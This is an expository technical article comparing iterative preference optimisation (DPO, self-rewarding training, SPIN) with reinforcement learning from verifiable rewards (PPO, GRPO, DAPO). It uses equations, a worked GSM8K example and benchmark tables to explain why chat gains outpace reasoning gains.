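# Why iterative preference optimisation improves chat more than reasoning, and what verifiable rewards change

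## How models are tuned on preferences and on checked answers

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In iterative preference optimisation, the model generates the answers itself, and its developers repeat the cycle with each newly trained version. Researchers adopted the method in 2023 and 2024 mainly to make chat assistants more helpful. It succeeded at that but often did little for mathematics and logic. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reported that the iterative methods then in use brought only moderate gains on standard reasoning tests, and sometimes losses.

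Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to check whether each answer is right, and training makes right answers more probable. Developers now train reasoning models largely this way. How the two procedures work explains why preference training did so little for reasoning and what the checking program changes.

### Imitation, preference pairs and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets those probabilities. A pretrained model continues text fluently but often answers questions badly, with repetition or irrelevant material, so developers usually go on to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers:

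$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the given answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as mimicry of the "golden" responses in the dataset. The dataset contains only answers to copy, with none marked as bad.

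Preference data fill that gap. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. People can choose between the responses, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Increasingly, though, the choice is made by an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. In *Tülu 3*, a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged the ratings, took the top response as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from those rated lower.

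A reward model does a similar job without writing anything. It is a language model with its word-predicting output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

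Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It can then score any number of new responses with little compute.

### Reward, with a leash

With a source of scores in hand, the obvious plan is to train the model towards responses that score highly. Developers almost always add a restraint:

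$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is the average reward over responses that the model generates. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a model that moves far from the reference may receive high scores for poor answers. Without the penalty, the model may also collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

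The standard way to pursue this goal in 2023 was reinforcement learning, which required training a separate reward model, generating fresh responses throughout training, and scoring each one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training.

### The DPO loss

The derivation starts from a known result: the objective above has an exact solution.

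$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its relative odds increase by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The rescaling constant, $Z(x)$, can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.

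Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Put the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, ask which parameters make the recorded preferences most probable, and the DPO loss follows:

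$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta(y_r)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The quantity $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model, so it is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. Multiplied by $\beta$, this change acts as an implicit reward, and the loss falls as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is 0.31. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest updates, while pairs with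 a wide margin get almost none.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.31 if the chosen response had fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 15. Such a fall in the chosen response is called likelihood displacement, and it matters a good deal for mathematics.

DPO is popular largely because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. In a side-by-side test, Lambert and colleagues needed about 4 hours on one machine for DPO and about 28 hours on two for a reinforcement learning run that reached similar, slightly lower scores. However, DPO is less directly connected to the original goal. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that no theorem establishes how much expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

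### One round of iterative preference optimisation

The original version of DPO runs once over a fixed collection of pairs, while the iterative version rebuilds the collection as the model changes. Two studies by overlapping teams at Meta and New York University use mostly the same iterative procedure but differ in how they rank the answers.

A round begins with the current model $M_t$ and a set of prompts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a separate fixed model wrote new prompts for every round in the style of human examples. Pang and colleagues used the same prompts in every round, such as the roughly 7,500 training problems of a school mathematics dataset.

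The model then generates several responses to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. Yuan and colleagues generated 4 per prompt, while Pang and colleagues generated 30.

The next step is to rank the responses. In the self-rewarding set-up, the model judges its own responses using a rubric that awards up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It writes a short justification for each response, then gives a total. Because these totals fluctuate, Yuan and colleagues averaged three for each response. Pang and colleagues had a program compare each solution's final answer with the answer in the dataset and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

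The developers then form preference pairs from the ranked responses. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and discarded ties, which left 3,964 pairs in one round and 6,942 in the next. Pang and colleagues used correct solutions as winners and incorrect ones as losers, making ten pairs per problem, or about 55,000 to 60,000 per round.

Training on the pairs with DPO yields $M_{t+1}$, which then generates the responses for the next round. Pang and colleagues added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. They also used each new model as the next reference, so the penalty for moving away from the reference keeps each model near its predecessor rather than near the initial model. Over four rounds, the model can still change a fair amount.

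Training methods also differ in how often they refresh the model that generates responses. Lanchantin and colleagues use $s$ for the number of training updates between refreshes. Offline training never refreshes the model, online training refreshes it after every update ($s=1$), and semi-online training falls anywhere in between. The iterative procedure just described is semi-online with a very large $s$.

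### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes, by matching a known answer, running a test or checking a constraint. Lambert and colleagues, who gave RLVR its name, kept the reward-minus-penalty goal and put a verification function $v$ where the reward model had been:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10; other groups use rewards of 1 and 0, or 1 and −1. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, each with a reference answer. The other half were instructions with a formal constraint, and a small program checked each type of constraint. Tasks outside mathematics can therefore be verifiable, such as a request for an answer in a prescribed format, while a request for a mathematical proof usually is not.

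Even numerical answers need careful checking, because the same number can be written as one half, 0.5 or 2/4. Lanchantin and colleagues used an open-source tool that recognises such equivalents. They also removed proof problems, which answer matching cannot check, and multiple-choice questions, where a guess can earn full reward. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead describes using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new answer would be $a+b+c$.

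In all of these set-ups, the program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps earns the same reward as a sound one. Some developers also score the intermediate steps, which Wang and colleagues call process-based rather than outcome-based reward, but this generally requires another learned model.

### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning uses the rewards more directly than DPO does. The model generates a response, something scores it, and an update makes the response's tokens more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. The score minus the expected score is called the *advantage*.

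Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017, estimates the expectation with a value model, a second network that predicts from the text so far how much reward will follow. PPO also limits each step by clipping the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the model generated the response, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token that began at 1 per cent therefore gains nothing further from the current batch once it passes 1.2 per cent.

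The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, which is expensive, and it has to make predictions at every token although the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response $i$ is

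$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $d$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the response gets that same advantage. The full objective puts it inside PPO's clipping:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

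where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, $|y_i|$ the length of the response in tokens, and $\varepsilon$ the clipping width. The last term is the familiar penalty for leaving the reference model. The *DAPO* developers dropped it, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began.

### Eight attempts at one problem

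In one problem from that school mathematics dataset, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so she sells 72 altogether. Suppose a model attempts the problem eight times and gets 72 in three of them. In some of the other five, it stops at 24, the figure for May, and in some it doubles instead of halving and gets 144.

For DPO, a program sorts the attempts into three correct and five incorrect. In Lanchantin and colleagues' version, it then picks one of each at random, which gives one of fifteen possible training pairs. The chosen solution might end in 72 and the rejected one in 144. The team also tried averaging the loss over all possible pairs and saw no substantial change.

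GRPO uses all eight attempts. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each incorrect one gets 0, so with three correct answers the group mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting the mean gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.625 and each incorrect attempt −0.375. These advantages sum to zero across the group. Dividing them by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives +1.29 and −0.77.

Other splits of the eight give other values:

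| Correct out of 8 | Possible DPO pairs | GRPO advantage before scaling (correct / incorrect) | After scaling (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | 7 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 3 | 15 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 4 | 16 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

The top and bottom rows matter most in practice because neither method gets a training signal from them. DPO has no chosen response if all eight attempts fail, and no rejected response if all eight succeed. In both cases, every reward in the GRPO group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software has to treat these groups as a special case. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, the number of possible DPO pairs is $k(G-k)$, and the standard deviation of the rewards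 is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Both are zero exactly when $k$ is 0 or $G$.

Silent groups are common. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, eight attempts will all fail about two times in three. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be silent across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise skipped roughly half of their mathematics samples in each batch.

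*DAPO* got around this by sampling until every batch was full of prompts with mixed results. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's written solution to the winning answers, so that a problem the model never solved could still produce a pair. In later rounds they also made sampling more random, hoping to get more wrong answers from a model that now made fewer. The written solution is an exception to the rule that an all-wrong group gives no training signal, but it comes from outside the model.

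The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. It shifts weight towards very easy and very hard problems, but an even split still counts most. In a 7–1 group the lone wrong answer gets −2.65, while in an even split every answer gets plus or minus 1. However, Bay and Yearick proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a prompt's whole update is proportional to the standard deviation, which is largest for an even split. Other things equal, a 7–1 group counts for 66 per cent as much as an even split with the division, and 44 per cent without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that the formula puts its greatest weight on prompts that are almost decided and very little on contested ones.

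*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing both the division and a second one, by response length, which makes the penalty per token for a wrong answer smaller as the answer gets longer. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO, uses reward minus group mean as its advantage, which gives the +0.625 and −0.375 above. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows that this is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each response with the average of the *others* in its group. Lanchantin and colleagues also use the unscaled form but call it GRPO.

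### The reward and the algorithm are separate choices

Many well-known systems use DPO with human or LLM preferences and GRPO with checked answers, but the mathematics doesn't require this pairing. DPO needs one response marked as better than another, and a checking program can do the marking. GRPO needs a number for each response, which can come from a reward model.

*DeepSeekMath* describes each training method by its data source, its reward function, and the algorithm that turns the reward into an update. The first GRPO runs used a learned reward model, although its training labels came from checking answers. The paper lists DPO as a method that uses rule-based correctness. These pairings are the reverse of those that later became familiar, in which GRPO uses checked answers and DPO uses preferences.

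| | Reward model or LLM judge | Checked answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yuan and colleagues; Lanchantin and colleagues, on chat | Pang and colleagues; Lanchantin and colleagues, on mathematics |
| PPO or GRPO | *DeepSeekMath*; Lanchantin and colleagues, on chat | Lambert and colleagues; *DAPO*; Lanchantin and colleagues, on mathematics |

PPO with a reward model, the standard method before DPO, also belongs in the lower left. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with DPO on the same preference data.

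This distinction matters when comparing results. A *DAPO* model is far better at mathematics than Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, but the two differ in reward, algorithm, prompts, base model and sampling frequency, so crediting the gap to reinforcement learning or to the checking program would be a guess. Lanchantin and colleagues' study is unusually useful because it covers all four cells with a single base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

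### The benchmarks

Chat and reasoning scores come from quite different instruments. An LLM judge produces the first three below, and a program produces the rest.

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. The score is the share on which a judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's liking for long answers.
- Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts from real users, with a judge comparing the model's responses to a baseline's.
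- MT-Bench asks multi-turn questions on subjects from roleplay and writing to mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 grades the responses out of 10.
- IFEval gives instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required format. It measures precise instruction following rather than general helpfulness.
- GSM8K, the source of the clips problem, consists of grade-school word problems with numerical answers.
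- MATH contains competition problems, harder and more varied than GSM8K's. Many papers report results on a subset of 500, MATH500.
- AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students, with an integer as the answer to every problem. A year's papers hold only 30 problems, so single runs are noisy, and the *DAPO* developers ran the 2024 set 32 times and averaged.

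## How large the gap between chat and reasoning gains is

In April 2024, Pang and colleagues wrote that iterative preference methods perform well on general instruction following but "typically make little improvement on reasoning tasks". They cited the self-rewarding study by Yuan and colleagues and a paper on self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). The self-rewarding results fit the claim, with some qualifications, but the SPIN results don't, because SPIN gained most on grade-school mathematics.

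### Self-rewarding training on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This produced $M_1$. In each of two further rounds, the model graded its own answers and trained with DPO on preference pairs based on those grades, producing $M_2$ and then $M_3$. Comparing $M_1$ with $M_3$ therefore shows any effect of preference training.

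| | SFT on answers only | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| GSM8K (%) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| MT-Bench: maths, coding, reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: the other five categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

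The chat gains are large. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate doubled, and on a separate set of 256 prompts GPT-4 preferred $M_3$ to $M_2$ in 47.7 per cent of cases and $M_2$ to $M_3$ in 12.5 per cent, with the rest ties. In the researchers' own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the advantage over the fine-tuned baseline grew with each round. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7 per cent of pairs at $M_1$ and 81.7 per cent at $M_3$. The chat gains seem to come from the preference pairs. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 answers to which the model had given full marks, the resulting model won 29 per cent of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30 per cent.

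GSM8K scores fell instead. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the three models' scores correspond to 795, 782 and 761 correct answers. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the drop of 34 problems is weak evidence that the training did harm, but much stronger evidence that mathematics did not improve nearly as much as chat did.

$M_3$ scores 7 points higher on GSM8K than the model fine-tuned on human answers alone. The entire improvement came from adding the grading examples to the fine-tuning data, before the model trained on any preference pairs, so comparing only these two models doesn't show that the self-rewarding procedure helps with mathematics.

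The fall of 4.4 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, deserves less weight because the evaluation took the option with the highest log-probability instead of having the model write an answer. Yuan and colleagues caution that scores of this kind may not reflect a model's true capability. When Pang and colleagues let the chat version of Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning on the same benchmark, it scored 77.8 per cent before any further training.

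The MT-Bench results are harder to interpret. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, the maths, coding and reasoning group rose by 0.34 points and the five chat categories by 0.55. The reasoning group's relative gain was larger, at 8.9 per cent against 6.4, because it started so much lower. Yuan and colleagues report larger relative gains in the chat categories, but only the absolute gains were larger there. Neither comparison is clearly right, because the scale stops at 10. The chat categories had 1.45 points left to gain and gained more than a third of them, while the reasoning group gained about a twentieth of what it had left.

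The individual categories don't split clearly into chat and reasoning either. Maths and reasoning each rose by 0.45, about as much as writing (0.48). Coding and humanities each rose by 0.10, while roleplay rose by 1.08. MT-Bench has ten questions in each category, too few to establish whether there is a gap.

A breakdown of AlpacaEval 2 by subject is more useful than comparing an LLM judge's verdicts on chat with a program's scores on mathematics, because the same judge compares answers in every category. GPT-4 sorted the 805 prompts into 20 categories and put 52 prompts under mathematics and logical reasoning. The self-rewarding model's win rate rose in most categories but not in that one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the gap isn't just a product of different scoring methods.

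The chat gain is harder to interpret because answers became 2.3 times as long and the 20.44 per cent win rate is not corrected for length. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) subtracted a small penalty for each character when scoring answers for training, and the resulting model wrote answers 42 per cent shorter. This change, aimed only at length, lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, which had no correction for length, from 29.1 to 22.1, but raised its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.3 to 38.1. The chat gain from self-rewarding training is probably real, given the blind comparisons, but the doubled win rate does not mean that the answers became twice as good.

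### SPIN and its mathematics score

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method meant to improve a fine-tuned model without new human data or a judge. Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that the company Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. In each round of SPIN, the model answers prompts from that same dataset. The dataset's answer is always the chosen response and the model's answer the rejected one, so nobody has to rank them. The model then trains on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's. Chen and colleagues prove that the process converges only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's.

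GSM8K accuracy rose from 26.76 per cent to 35.10 after one round, then to 35.78, 38.06 and 38.97 over the next three. The total gain of 12.2 points was the largest on any of the suite's six benchmarks, ahead of a truthfulness test. Chat also improved, with the MT-Bench score rising from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds. Logic gained less over those rounds, with accuracy rising from 49.6 to 51.2 per cent on a formal fallacies test and from 56.2 to 59.4 per cent on a causal judgement test.

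So SPIN is a counterexample to the claim as Pang and colleagues worded it, but an imperfect one, because the chosen answers came from stronger models rather than from the model being trained. The method is closer to imitation with added negative examples than to learning from a ranking of the model's own attempts. The negative examples do seem to matter, since another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same dialogues lowered the GSM8K score slightly, to 25.85.

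The SPIN paper also reports results from ordinary preference training. Hugging Face had trained the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat answers that GPT-4 had rated. That model scored 33.43 on GSM8K, a gain of 6.7 points. When Chen and colleagues instead trained on the UltraFeedback pairs after the last round of SPIN, the GSM8K score fell by a point, although the average over the six benchmarks rose.

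### Fourteen preference datasets

Because these results depend so much on the starting model, single experiments don't settle much. Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison of preference training, varying the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model or the prompts one at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 13B that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The reasoning category combines GSM8K with Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. The instruction-following category combines two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval.

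To compare the datasets, they trained the model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets separately, counting UltraFeedback twice because it has two ways of rating answers. Each run was a single round of offline training, so the results are evidence about preference training in general rather than the iterative kind. The table gives the change in points from the starting model, which scored 44.2 on instruction following and 47.8 on reasoning.

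| Preference dataset | Source | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, average of separate ratings | Synthetic | +8.6 | +3.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | Synthetic | +6.9 | +1.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | +6.6 | +2.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | +6.5 | +2.6 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 preferences | Synthetic | +2.1 | +1.3 |
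| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| SHP-2 | Web | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| HelpSteer | Human | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| StackExchange | Web | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, human preferences | Human | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| PRM800k | Human | −0.8 | +1.9 |

DPO improved instruction following with 13 of the 14 datasets, by 3.0 points on average across all 14. It improved reasoning with seven, worsened it with six and left it unchanged with one, for an average gain of 0.5 points. Only PRM800k, a dataset of human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions, improved reasoning more than instruction following.

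Chat generally improved without reasoning getting worse. The four datasets that improved instruction following most, by 7.2 points on average, also improved reasoning by 2.3 points. A good preference dataset seems to improve both, but reasoning only about a third as much. That ratio is only a rough guide, since accuracy on GSM8K and win rate on AlpacaEval measure different things.

The small benefit to reasoning also depends on the model. When Ivison and colleagues repeated their DPO recipe on the newer Llama 3 8B, instruction following rose by 7.8 points and reasoning fell by 2.4.

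In another of their experiments, they continued reinforcement learning against a reward model for longer than usual. AlpacaEval scores kept improving, while GSM8K and IFEval scores got worse. IFEval tests instruction following, but a program marks it. The gap may therefore depend partly on whether a judge or a program does the scoring, and not only on whether the task is chat or reasoning.

### A case where mathematics improved

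Dong and colleagues used a nearly standard form of the iterative procedure and got a clear gain in mathematics. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on a mixture of instruction data that included mathematics, and trained a reward model on a wide collection of public preference data. Then they ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each, pairing the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. For comparison, they trained another model with ordinary offline DPO.

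| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 | 64.6 |

The 6.5-point gain on GSM8K was sizeable, since it removed a quarter of the model's errors. It was also fairly robust. The model trained with the length penalty scored 78.8, and one trained with a different reward model that was weaker at judging reasoning scored 78.9. Coding scores fell by 0.6 points on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and by 1.5 on MBPP, a similar benchmark.

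However, offline DPO had already produced most of the mathematics gain. The iterative model was 8.8 points ahead of the offline one on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.9 points ahead on GSM8K, or about 12 problems. Dong and colleagues could push AlpacaEval 2 as high as 44.8, but scores on the academic benchmarks then dropped significantly, and they chose a more moderate model. They believe the abilities behind the better academic scores came from pretraining and fine-tuning, and that preference training helped the model use them. Their reason is that 60,000 prompts are a tiny amount of data compared with what the earlier stages used.

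DPO also raised mathematics scores in Tülu 3 and in Olmo 3, a later open model from the same institute.

### Newer models

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct repeat of the self-rewarding experiment. The team applied the procedure to Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematics models, with mathematics problems as prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, three rounds of self-graded preference training changed scores very little. The 7B model went from 88.2 to 88.3 on GSM8K and from 69.0 to 70.2 on MATH. The 72B model went from 92.9 to 92.8 on GSM8K and from 76.4 to 76.1 on MATH.

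GSM8K had little room left for improvement, but other tests had plenty. On OlympiadBench, the 7B model scored 37.6 both before and after training, and the 72B model rose from 41.8 to 44.0. Judging their own answers improved the models little, even though they were strong at mathematics and the prompts were mathematical.

Zhang and colleagues did somewhat better when the model compared candidate next steps in a solution instead of grading whole answers. The 7B model rose from 69.5 to 73.3 on MATH over three rounds, and the 72B model from 75.6 to 76.6.

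Small models show a similar pattern. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) reports tests on three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. DPO on randomly drawn pairs raised GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points. On MATH, it helped one model slightly and made the other two worse. Using more difficult negative examples brought gains of 2.3 to 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.5 to 1.9 on MATH, so the benefit of preference training depended heavily on the choice of pairs.

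Chat gains remain easy to produce. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on dialogues, then ran ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback as a baseline. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.8 to 19.2 per cent for Llama and from 8.5 to 17.2 per cent for Qwen. This metric adjusts for answer length, so longer answers cannot fully explain the gains.

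### The gap that remains

Preference training on general prompts almost always raises chat scores, and several models trained this way doubled or tripled their AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Its effect on mathematics and reasoning is smaller and less predictable. When people or models ranked the answers, the change in mathematics and reasoning scores over a full course of training ranged from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of nearly 7. Only SPIN, which took its chosen answers from a dataset, gained much more.

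"Little improvement" therefore understates the effect of preference training as a whole, but it fairly describes what repeating the training adds. On GSM8K, two rounds of self-rewarding lowered the score by 2.6 points, three rounds on the Qwen models changed it by a tenth of a point, and the iterative model in *RLHF Workflow* scored less than a point above its offline counterpart, though it scored far higher in chat.

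Repeated rounds of preference optimisation can improve reasoning. Pang and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 70B for four rounds on preference pairs labelled by whether the final answer was correct, and its GSM8K score rose from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent.

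## First explanation: the feedback does not track correctness

Models improved at mathematics when Pang and colleagues ranked answers by correctness, but not when Yuan and colleagues let the model rank its own. The simplest explanation is that the model's rankings were only weakly related to correctness. DPO trains the model to favour the chosen answers, whatever the reason they were chosen. If those answers are clearer and fuller but no more often correct, the trained model will write clearer, fuller answers with the same mistakes.

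### The judge's rubric

Yuan and colleagues gave their judge a rubric that adds one point for each of five criteria. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, even if incomplete, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. It earns the fourth for being well organised, helpful and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth for being tailored to the user, reflecting expert knowledge and containing nothing superfluous.

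None of the five points is explicitly for correctness. The judge also has no reference answer, and its written justification is limited to 100 words, which is short for checking a long calculation. In the clips problem, a solution that doubles instead of halving and gets 144 is relevant, covers the whole question and may be neatly laid out. A strict judge could withhold the third point because a wrong total is hardly useful, or the fifth because an expert would not make that mistake. But it would first have to notice the mistake, and the rubric does not include an instruction to check for one.

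The judge's training had the same emphasis. The training data came from conversations in which people had ranked several answers to one prompt. A model wrote evaluations of those answers, and Yuan and colleagues kept the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human ranking. The judge therefore learned to grade chat roughly as people do, and its 81.7 per cent agreement with human rankings is poor evidence of how well it could grade mathematics.

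Zhang and colleagues tried the same rubric on complex mathematical solutions, with the stronger GPT-4o as judge. Its scores agreed with human evaluation at a rate of only 0.32. When GPT-4o instead compared two candidates for the next step of a solution, agreement rose to 0.88. The two figures are not quite comparable, because random guessing would get half of the pairwise comparisons right but would match scores on a longer scale less often. Even so, 0.32 is very low for a signal used to train mathematical reasoning.

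### The generation-verification gap

Self-rewarding training rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so that a model can learn from its own judgements. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that can be measured. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a model $f$. A model $g$ judges $f$'s answers, and a weighting $w_g$ makes the answers with good verdicts count for more. The generation-verification gap is the resulting rise in accuracy:

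$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f)$$

In the simplest version, $g$ throws out every answer below some score, and the gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap is how much accuracy one round of self-training would gain if the model learned to reproduce the remaining answers perfectly.

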